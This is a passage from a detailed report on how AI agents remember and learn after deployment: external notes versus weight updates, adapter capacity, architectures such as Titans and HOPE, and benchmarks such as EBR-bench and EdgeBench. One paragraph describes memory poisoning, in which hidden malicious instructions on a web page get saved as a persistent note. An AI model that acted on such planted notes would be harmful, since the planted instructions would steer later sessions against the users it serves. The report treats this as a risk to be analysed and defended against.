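The two papers largely agree on what evidence would count. Xu and colleagues propose introducing an agent to concepts one at a time over many sessions, then testing it on new combinations of them. Researchers would compare notes about past cases, notes that state rules, weight updates and a mixture of these, using the same model and resources. If a system with fixed weights consistently matched one that updates its weights, Xu and colleagues' performance claim would fail in that field. A memory whose advantage kept growing with experience, lasted through long gaps and extended to new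 combinations would favor the memory-centric view. If the advantage appeared only on repeats and near-repeats while a system with updated weights handled the new combinations, that would favor the diary comparison. Showing that the agent falls back to its old level without its notes would not distinguish the two views, because both sides expect that result. Nobody has yet run the full comparison on a leading model, but agents that practice with fixed weights and attempts to store memories in the weights provide partial evidence.

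### Why developers may prefer an outside store

Developers have good reasons to keep facts about individual people outside the model, even if the weights would store them equally well. The user can read and correct a note. ChatGPT, for example, shows a summary of what it remembers, and the user can correct a line by typing over it. The developer can also limit where a note applies. ChatGPT's project-only memory lets chats within a project refer to one another but to nothing outside it.

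Deletion is probably the strongest reason. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw their consent and the organization has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The right has exceptions, including for data that the law requires the organization to keep. An organization can find and remove a line in a database. Training, however, spreads a fact over many weights that also serve other purposes, so the fact is hard to locate, remove without damaging the model, and confirm as gone. Giving each user a small separate set of weights would let a company delete everything about that user at once, but correcting a single fact would still be difficult.

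Facts stored outside the model can be erased, but doing so may take several steps. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. On personal accounts, it may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. Deleting a fact may not remove it from a model that has already been trained on it.

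Outside stores are easy to write to, which also makes them vulnerable. If an agent reads a web page that contains hidden malicious instructions and saves them as a note, that note can affect every later session that retrieves it. Xu and colleagues model the risk by giving each contact with outside text a small probability *p* of leaving such a note. After *N* contacts, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming that nobody detects or deletes any. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is 63% after a thousand contacts. Filters and regular cleaning lower the risk, and someone who finds the harmful note can delete it. If the agent had trained on the same page, the developer might have to restore an earlier version of the weights and lose whatever else the model had learned since.

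Notes can also remain usable after a developer replaces the model that wrote them. The new model can read in the same text files that Acme prefers email. If the developer had instead trained the old model on this information, the updated weights would generally not fit the new model. The developer would have to repeat the training, which requires having kept the original records anyway.

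## Attempts to store memories in the weights

A saved note helps only if software finds it and puts it into the context window. If a user's history were in the weights, it could influence every answer without a search. Calculations suggest that the weights have plenty of room for years of notes, and that giving each user a small private addition to a shared model is affordable. Getting the memories into the weights is harder than storing them there.

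### How many bits a weight can hold

Suppose a project has produced 1 MB of notes, which is about 170,000 words or 8 million bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a weight can hold by training small language models on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

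Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as birth dates and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per weight in a form they could use to answer questions, but this required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per weight.

A private addition to a shared model would probably be an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights attached to a frozen model. In LoRA, the common kind, a table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, apart from a scaling factor, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. The length of their shorter side is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 17 million weights, a rank-8 adapter adds 65,536.

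*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test on adapters and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight. Adapters stored more per weight at higher ranks. They also stored more on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter with 1.15 million weights stored 2.0 bits per weight, or about 290 KB, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

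*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the published range for whole models as 2 to 4 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in its own small models.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Weights needed for 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 2.2 million |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 | 2.4 to 4 million |
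| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 10 million |

Even at the lowest estimate, storage would take only 10 million weights, or 0.001% of a trillion-weight model. Real notes would need fewer, because ordinary English compresses well.

### What a billion private memories would cost

An adapter with 25 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 50 MB. Adapters for a billion users would take up 50 petabytes, or 2,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, before backups. A large company could afford this. A full private copy of a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte even at one byte per weight, so giving one to every user would require 20,000 times as much storage as the adapters. Plain notes need by far the least storage, at 1 MB per user or one petabyte in total.

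Private weights also make a model more expensive to run. A server normally answers many users at once with the same weights, so it can read those weights from memory once for the whole group. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in language models, points out that a separate memory state for each user would disrupt this sharing. Most of the computation can still use the shared weights if each user has only a small adapter, but none of it can if each user has a full private copy.

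The company also has to keep each adapter as a file on its servers while the user is away, and software has to load it when the user returns. A memory made of private weights therefore still needs storage outside the shared model.

### Writing a fact that comes up once

The 2-bit figure depends on 1,000 exposures to each fact, but a user may mention only once that Acme Corp prefers email. Developers can make up the difference by having a model restate the material in many ways. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on recent research papers and had a language model grade the adapted models' answers to questions about them. Training on questions and answers written by GPT-4.1 instead of the original text raised the average grade from 3.2 to 5.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 4.6 to 5.4 for Qwen3-8B.

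In another test, one large adapter could not reliably learn an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens. The phone book contains at most about a million bits, which should fit in a large adapter, so the problem was probably the training. Splitting the same number of weights among several small adapters, each trained on part of the phone book, kept accuracy high as long as the right adapter was active for each question.

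In that test, the researchers selected the right adapter themselves. When they used similarity search to choose among adapters trained on different papers, accuracy dropped sharply and could fall below that of a single adapter trained on all the papers. Splitting a memory across adapters therefore brings back the search problem that storing it in the weights was supposed to avoid.

How much a model memorizes also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training examples for a task. Training an adapter to reproduce the example answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secret numbers by chance and so earned no reward for them. Rewarding a model for good work would probably also fail to teach it a customer's address.

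### Titans: a module that changes as the model reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, adds a small network called the memory module to a language model. During use, the module stores memories by changing its own weights as the model reads, while the rest of the model stays frozen.

For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers: a key, which later queries can match, and a value, which is the content to store. The module *M* calculates a guess at the value *v* from the key *k*, and its error is

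ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖².

A large error means that the input was unexpected. The module's weights then change in the direction that reduces the error:

*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇ℓ

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ.

Here *θ* sets how strongly the new error counts. The term with *η* carries over part of the previous change, so the module also stores what comes just after a surprise. The factor *α* sets how much the module forgets, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The model computes all three from the input, using what it learned in training. To retrieve something, it runs a query through the module without changing the module's weights.

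In the version that did best on long texts, the model processes the text in segments. For each segment, the module first supplies related stored material, which the model reads together with the segment. The result then updates the module.

The largest model had 760 million weights. In a test that hides one piece of information in 16,000 tokens of other text, this version of Titans retrieved it 95% to 98% of the time across three variants of the task. Mamba2, another design that compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, retrieved it 0% to 5% of the time. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model did better than GPT-4, but the Titans model had trained on that kind of task and GPT-4 apparently had not.

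These results show that the module can retain details from a long text while the model works through it, but they do not show lasting learning. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later module of this kind, says that typically nothing learned carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. It therefore prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training."

A small independent test found little learning even before any clearing. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own version. The memory module helped when they trained it with the rest of the model, raising a ranking score on a movie recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.43. They then froze everything else and let only the module keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more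 passes it slowly declined. They suggest one reason may be that the frozen part kept producing keys and values in the old way, which no longer suited the changing module. Their models were small and read text in short pieces, so a larger version might do better.

### HOPE: layers that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to much more of the model. In an ordinary language model, attention responds to each new token at once but keeps nothing after the context is gone, while the feed-forward layers hold lasting knowledge but never change during use. The paper's HOPE model adds update rates between these extremes through a chain of blocks, from fast ones that change after short stretches of text to slow ones that change after long stretches. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still contain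 part of it.

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest complete HOPE model had 1.3 billion weights. The researchers also replaced the feed-forward layers of an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model with these blocks and trained it on another 15 billion tokens.

In the most relevant experiment, models learned two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. A standard model largely lost the first language after learning the second. A model with blocks that update at three speeds did nearly as well as when it had learned only one. In the BABILong test, a fine-tuned HOPE stayed above 90% accuracy with 10 million tokens of text. Standard attention still did better at retrieving single details from shorter texts.

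*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release). Liu said that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." More broadly, he objected that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a system that truly learned on the job would have to gather its own data and work out which problem to solve. Having several learning systems in one model also makes it hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

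The language experiment supports Liu's description. The model forgot much less, but researchers chose both languages and supplied the lessons. Behrouz was also cautious when an investor asked how far the work had come toward continual learning, saying that it might be enough, "but I doubt that."

### Training on the text at the time of use

HOPE and Titans both need specially designed memory components. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly standard model and continues its training on whatever text it is given. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After each batch of 1,000 tokens, the system measures how well the model predicted them and adjusts its weights to predict them better. A 128,000-token document therefore causes 128 updates, and the weights store a compressed version of the text that attention no longer covers.

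Only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model's blocks change. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

Updating an ordinary model in this way does not work well. In a small demonstration without attention, the updates barely improved on having no memory. The method succeeds because the original training prepares the model for the updates. For each training text, the system makes the same updates it would make in use, measures the model's predictions along the way, and then adjusts the starting weights to improve those predictions. With this preparation, the demonstration model did almost as well as one with full attention.

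The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. With up to 128,000 tokens of context, the updating model predicted text better than one with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. Mamba 2 and another compressing design fell behind as the text grew longer. This is good evidence that weights can do some of the work of a long context window. But the experiment measured average prediction over all tokens, which can improve even if the model loses individual details. Tandon and colleagues compare the method to a student who remembers the intuition from a first lecture but not the lecturer's first word. This kind of memory would suit a project's general conventions better than a customer's account number.

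Cartridges, a 2025 method, does the training ahead of time. It builds on context distillation, which uses two copies of a model. One copy answers questions about a document it has been given, and the other is trained to match those answers without the document. If *c* is the document, *x* a question and *y* an answer, training minimizes the difference between the probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) from the first copy and *p*(*y* | *x*) from the second. A language model usually writes the questions.

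*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes Cartridges as doing this work when computers would otherwise be idle. Cartridges leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the result as a trained prefix, a set of internal values that the model uses as if they came from preceding text. The prefix is much smaller than the set of values the model would compute from the full document. It falls between a note and a change to the weights, because it comes from training but still takes up space in the context.

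### Turning a document into an adapter

Distillation has to be run again for every document, and each run can take minutes. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the adapter that distillation would produce. An earlier system, Text-to-LoRA, also generated adapters from text in one step, but its training data was narrow and it stored the contents of documents poorly.

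In Doc-to-LoRA, the frozen language model reads the document. A second network, which has 309 million weights, takes the model's internal values at each layer and produces a rank-8 adapter for that layer. For a long document, the second network makes a separate adapter for each chunk and joins them. The language model can then answer questions without the document in its context window.

In one test, a model with 2 billion weights and an 8,000-token context window had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text. Doc-to-LoRA's accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the second network had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens. For a 128,000-token text, answering from the adapter used less than 50 MB of extra memory, compared with over 12 GB with the text in context.

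Real documents were harder. On short passages from SQuAD, a reading test, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. The table shows this relative score for three tests with longer documents, and the time needed to store one document.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 48% | 53% | 0.2 seconds |
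| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 75% | 53% | 48% | about 7 minutes |
| Distillation on the actual test question | 90% | 104% | 95% | about 40 seconds |

The last method cannot serve as a memory because it requires knowing the question in advance. But its scores show that an adapter of this size can hold what is needed for a given answer. Scores in the other two rows are much lower on two of the tests, so the difficulty is in preparing for questions not yet asked. Results also varied by model. With Mistral-7B, every method of storing long documents in the weights did about as badly as giving the model no document.

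The adapters also worsened answers to questions unrelated to the stored text. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked SQuAD questions without their passages. The model scored 0.096, about half of what it scored with that sentence in its prompt. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because the second network was trained only on questions related to the stored text, and they suggest adding unrelated ones. A personal memory would be active in every conversation, and most conversations would have little to do with any given fact in it, so this flaw would need fixing before adapters could serve that purpose.

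### From one document to years of use

All of these methods can make a model remember newly supplied text, and several extend the length of text it can handle, but a personal memory would have to take in new material for years. The longest input in these experiments is HOPE's 10 million tokens, while a single question in the larger version of LongMemEval-V2 comes with 115 million. The models are also small, with at most 14 billion weights (in one of Back and colleagues' tests), while outside estimates put leading models at around a trillion. Larger models may absorb facts more easily, but Back and colleagues found that the benefit of size was uneven, with almost no gain between 1.7 and 8 billion weights.

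None of these experiments tested removing one fact from a memory while leaving the rest intact. In Titans and test-time training, successive updates change the same weights, so there is no separate part to remove. Doc-to-LoRA may make removal easier because it makes each chunk's adapter independently and then adds their effects together. A developer could remove a chunk exactly by leaving out its adapter. To correct one line, the developer could edit the text and make a new adapter in under a second. Both operations require records outside the model, and the second requires the original text, so the adapter would be a fast copy of the notes and would not replace them.

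### Combining notes with slow changes to the model

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues argue in *Position* (March 2026) that neither outside notes nor constant weight updates will be enough. They object that notes pile up or lose important details when compressed, and that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes. Frequent weight updates risk catastrophic forgetting, and a separate module like the one in Titans only moves that risk to another component.

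The proposal has a core model and two memories. Working memory holds what the current task needs, like a context window. Long-term memory keeps facts and experiences between tasks, and the system can add to it immediately. During quiet periods, the system replays what it has collected, merges or discards some of it, and occasionally trains the core model on what remains. This training is meant to improve general skills rather than memorize individual events.

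In the sales example, Acme's preference for email would go into long-term memory the same day. After hundreds of late deliveries to many customers, the core model might learn to write better apologies, but it would not need to learn Acme's preference.

The paper compares ways of building the long-term memory. It rates raw data, such as text, as fast to update and easy to delete from, but limited in how well it generalizes. It rates memories stored in a network's weights as compact and better at generalizing, but likely to interfere with one another and hard to delete selectively.

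This division fits the experimental results fairly well, since the weight-based methods were better at absorbing long texts than at managing individual facts. But the paper is a proposal and does not test the complete system. It also leaves open how the system would decide what to train on and when. Infrequent training that draws on the long-term memory could plausibly reduce forgetting, as the paper predicts, but this is untested in the proposed design.

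## Improving with practice while the weights stay fixed

People usually get better at a difficult task by repeating it. An agent with fixed weights has to rely on notes or other records of earlier attempts to improve. In July 2026, leading models showed no improvement with practice in a test based on a board game. By autumn, newer models were improving at the same game, although the gains were mostly modest and hard to measure precisely.

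### Thirty attempts at an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built a test of learning called EBR-bench from Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it in training. It also involves very little spatial reasoning, so weak image understanding should not hold a model back. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. In those five days, a player can complete up to 21 objectives, such as finishing a mission or unlocking a reward.

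A model plays these five days repeatedly. It gets the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards and a map, but must discover the objectives itself. The scaffold compacts the history several times during a single playthrough, so Epoch encourages the model to keep notes in a directory. These notes are its only reliable way to retain specific details.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game up to 30 times. Epoch told them that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count, which left 24 of the 30 free for experiments. Scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player had reached. In playthroughs 21 to 24, Gemini stopped practicing and ended each game as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

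The models' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 points per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points and got fewer than eight rounds. They often chased objectives while leaving nearby threats in place, and they did not get better at this with practice.

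The models also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a 24-card deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices produce 32 broad types of deck, so someone with two dozen practice playthroughs would try many of them. But depending on the model, between half and all of the practice playthroughs used the same type. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

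To test whether the models were writing poor notes or were unable to use good ones, Epoch gave them a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. They completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert. So better notes would have helped, but the models also had trouble applying good advice. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow helped more.

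A study of three other competitive games found a similar weakness. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese digest of the paper by Yingying Guo and colleagues, reports that 32 students played 709 matches. Twenty-nine improved on measures specific to each game, and the students generally moved from grabbing the largest immediate gain to planning ahead. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves from experience got better only briefly and intermittently. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their play but could not turn those reflections into reusable changes in behavior.

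### Why a higher first score is not learning

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which came out the year before. But they were already better in their first playthroughs, so the improvement came from whatever their developers had changed between releases. In *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, Chen (2026) reports on another of Epoch's game tests, in which leading models could barely win the strategy game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting. Those gains are also from one model to the next, so they don't show that any model improved by playing.

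In late July, Epoch introduced a learning score to separate practice from starting ability. It runs the same model under two conditions. In one, the model plays ten times and keeps the better score from its last two playthroughs. In the other, it plays only twice, with instructions to score as high as possible right away, and again keeps the better score. Then

learning score = best of the last two after eight practice games − best of two without practice.

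If a model completes 7 objectives without practice and 10 with it, its learning score is 3. A newer model that completes 12 in both conditions plays better but has a learning score of zero. The score for each condition is the better of exactly two games, so a long run doesn't get more chances at a lucky result.

The score leaves out anything the model learns during its first two games, because the model can take notes in the short run too. The score also has a ceiling, since a model that completes 19 of the 21 objectives without practice can gain at most two more, however well it learns.

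Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a leaderboard for a test made up of six sequences of related tasks, also reports overall performance separately from improvement due to experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both simply using earlier tasks kept in their context, had nearly the same average reward (0.196 and 0.189), but their average gains from experience differed more (0.241 and 0.189).

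### Human players and a banned card

Epoch also wanted a better human comparison than one expert. Between mid-July and mid-August, 15 people from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks played under conditions as close as possible to the models'. Some had played Earthborne Rangers before. They used a text interface built on the same game software. They had ten playthroughs but could finish early, and only the last two counted. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labeled "better than AI," and another 25% for reaching 15. Two people dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

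People cannot become beginners again, so Epoch computed their learning scores by comparing their last two games with their first two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early games would not count and might have used them to explore. Epoch did not see anyone treat those games as throwaways, but human and AI learning scores are still not directly comparable.

Scores jumped when GPT-6 Astra came out. Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarizes an October 7 update, reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. The best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had played it too, but none had found a way to make full use of it.

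Epoch AI considered this a legitimate way to play, but in September it removed the card from the game and the reference materials because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick." Several other leading models scored about the same without the card, so their older results should still be comparable. Epoch now finds that leading models play better on average than the median person in its study and occasionally match the best.

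Perfect scores alone do not show that Astra learned from practice. It could have worked out the card's value from the text before its first move, or discovered it over several games. The learning score would help distinguish these cases, because a trick that takes practice to find should be missing from most of the short runs.

The October update also covers a new multi-agent scaffold. Epoch had seen models keep repeating the same strategies, so it let a lead agent hand games to up to four subagents, which can play at the same time. The lead agent can start the scored games only after all practice games have finished. The leaderboard still uses single-agent runs.

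### The audit and the autumn learning scores

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an independent benchmark auditor, to review the first version of EBR-bench. The auditors considered it extremely well built as a game test, but wrote that as a test of learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting," meaning that the setup kept models from showing how much they could learn. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

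The auditors proposed making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs. Epoch AI declined to force reorganization or give warnings because it considers coping with compaction and keeping good notes part of the skill it is measuring. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them when the extra games made little difference. Epoch also acknowledged that models could probably learn more than the test shows.

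Epoch's own experiments give the auditors some support. In August it compared compacting the history at 250,000 tokens with compacting it when it fills about 90% of the context window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A technical setting unrelated to the game can therefore change a model's score as much as practice does.

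At the time of the audit, learning scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives in one experimental setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models were completing two to three more. Epoch has also observed that more capable models write better notes.

The exact figures should be treated with caution because Epoch now usually runs each condition only five times and reports the gain of five without a margin of error. In August it also made the instructions clearer that models must find the objectives themselves, which may have helped them use their practice games. Still, gains in several models are less likely to be luck than a gain in one, and July's finding of no improvement no longer holds for the best models.

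The notes directory served much the same function for Opus 5.5 as it had for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 seems to have a better policy for what to try, what to write down and how to use those notes later.

### EdgeBench: twelve hours on one piece of work

ByteDance researchers reported steady improvement from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the same month that Epoch reported none from either model. Their test, *EdgeBench* (2026), consists of 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. An agent gets at least 12 hours per task, and human experts would need 57 hours on average.

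During a task, the agent can run its own checks any number of times and submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The researchers record the agent's best score so far. Averaged over all the tasks, Opus 4.8's best score was 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve.

These averages closely follow a curve called a log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time:

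*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*β*).

Here *S* is the average score after time *t*, and *C* is the ceiling the curve approaches. The score reaches half of *C* at time *m*, and a larger *β* makes the rise steeper. The curve fitted each model's average almost perfectly. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining scores to within about a point.

They propose an explanation in which each task consists of many connected parts, and solving some parts makes others easier. Let *x* be the fraction of the attainable score reached so far. Progress then depends both on what the agent has already solved, *x*, and on what remains, 1 − *x*:

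d*x*/d(log *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*).

The solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid. Time enters as a logarithm because the theory assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the search needed. This assumption is plausible, but the close fit is weak evidence for it because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The pattern also appears only in averages. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

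A best-so-far score can never fall, and it tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. To check for this, the researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, with twelve hours per task in both. The agent either worked continuously or made six two-hour attempts from scratch and kept only the best result. Continuous work scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts scored 36.1, so what the agent carried forward added about seven points.

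That advantage can come from the work already done as well as from lessons learned. An agent that spends six hours speeding up a program can build on the faster program in the seventh hour, even if it has learned nothing it could use on another program. In EBR-bench, each playthrough starts again from the first day, so the model keeps its notes and compacted history but none of its progress in the game. EdgeBench, by contrast, mostly measures improvement within one piece of work, although its eight game tasks are closer to EBR-bench because agents have to develop strategies over many rounds of play.

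GPT-5.5 improved within a single task when it had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw data. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When general changes to the signal processing stopped helping, scores for the separate parts of the analysis showed that the model of the wave's source was the weakest. The agent concentrated on that part, and 17 submissions raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0. It then kept the source model fixed and repaired smaller errors. The agent clearly used feedback well, but much of what it gained was a better analysis of this particular event.

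*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. More of the newer models' submissions improved the score, though these models did not consistently submit more often.

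Matching agents on their first scores removes an obvious head start, but it does not separate learning from general ability. A first submission may be a rough draft, which a better programmer will improve faster without having learned more from the feedback. The doubling time is good evidence that newer agents make faster progress on long tasks, but weaker evidence of how much they would carry over to the next task.

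### Learning from customer service feedback

In ordinary use, an agent handles many separate cases and sometimes learns afterward whether it got them right. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether a model with fixed weights can improve from such feedback alone. They used 97 simulated banking tasks, with another language model playing the customer. The agent succeeds only if it leaves the bank's database in exactly the right state. It starts without knowing the bank's rules and has to search for them in about 700 policy documents.

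Each agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. One version kept nothing between attempts. Another was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote a lesson. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The lessons were short rules for what to do in a given situation, and the agent could search them in later conversations.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers. They also let each model read the rules the other had collected, without adding to them.

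| Model and memory | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told only right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet 5's rules | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral Large's rules | 31.4% | 46 |

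With corrections, Mistral's success rate was 2.6 times as high as without memory. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, it solved 22. Mistral would probably have solved a few of those by luck in a second run without memory, so the rules may not account for all 22. But the effect is clear in the success rates over time, which stayed flat without memory. With corrections, Mistral went from 9 tasks solved on the first pass to 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48.

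Learning without corrections was much harder. When Mistral knew only whether it had succeeded, it solved just 5 of the 84 tasks. A failure showed that something was wrong but not what to do instead, so the agent could record only what to avoid. But after solving a task, it solved that task again on the next pass 88% of the time, compared with 65% when it received corrections.

Real feedback would be less helpful than the test's verdicts and corrections, which were always accurate. Customers may respond late, be wrong or not respond at all. Tablan and colleagues also ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, whose memory system, Spark, stored the rules, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

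A more basic objection is that the agent may just be storing answers, since it sees every task four times and the corrections contain the solution. The researchers reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognize when a rule applies. They add that one model's rules helped the other. This shows that a model can use rules it didn't write, but the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers could have helped it too.

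The first pass is a better test of whether lessons carry over to new tasks. By the time an agent reached the later tasks, its memory held rules from most of the earlier ones. If those rules had been useful more widely, the agent should have beaten the version without memory on tasks it had never seen. Mistral with corrections solved 9 tasks on that pass and Mistral without memory solved 6, a difference small enough to be chance. The clear gains came on repeats, as we would expect from Xu and colleagues' comparison of agent memory to a diary. But the researchers think each banking task depends mainly on a rule of its own. If so, there was little to learn from the other tasks, and even a very good learner would have shown no gain on the first pass.

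## Changing the weights after deployment

The banking agents kept their lessons in notes and improved mostly on tasks they had already seen. A developer could instead continue training the model after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities during new training.

### How new training erases old abilities

A toy model has two weights, *w* and *v*, and two tasks. For task A it outputs *w* + *v*, which should equal 2, and for task B it outputs *w*, which should equal 3. After training on task A, both weights are 1, so the answer to A is right.

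Training on task B now reduces the squared error (*w* − 3)². Each step moves *w* against the slope of the error, 2(*w* − 3). With a step size of 0.25, *w* goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and settles at 3. The answer to task A rises with *w* and ends at 4, twice what it should be. Training never corrects this because it no longer measures the error on task A.

The model could have learned both tasks, since *w* = 3 and *v* = −1 gets both right. But *v* doesn't affect the answer to task B, so training on B alone leaves *v* at 1.

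The same thing happens in full-sized models. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from an AI company, describes an experiment with an assistant that had to learn the contents of a company's internal documents. Yiran, a reader who posted notes on the work, gives these results:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
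| Trained on the documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on a mix with 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
| Same mix, then trained to imitate the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents more than doubled the model's knowledge of the company but nearly halved its score for following instructions. The last two rows show two remedies, replaying old material and distillation.

### Mixing in old data

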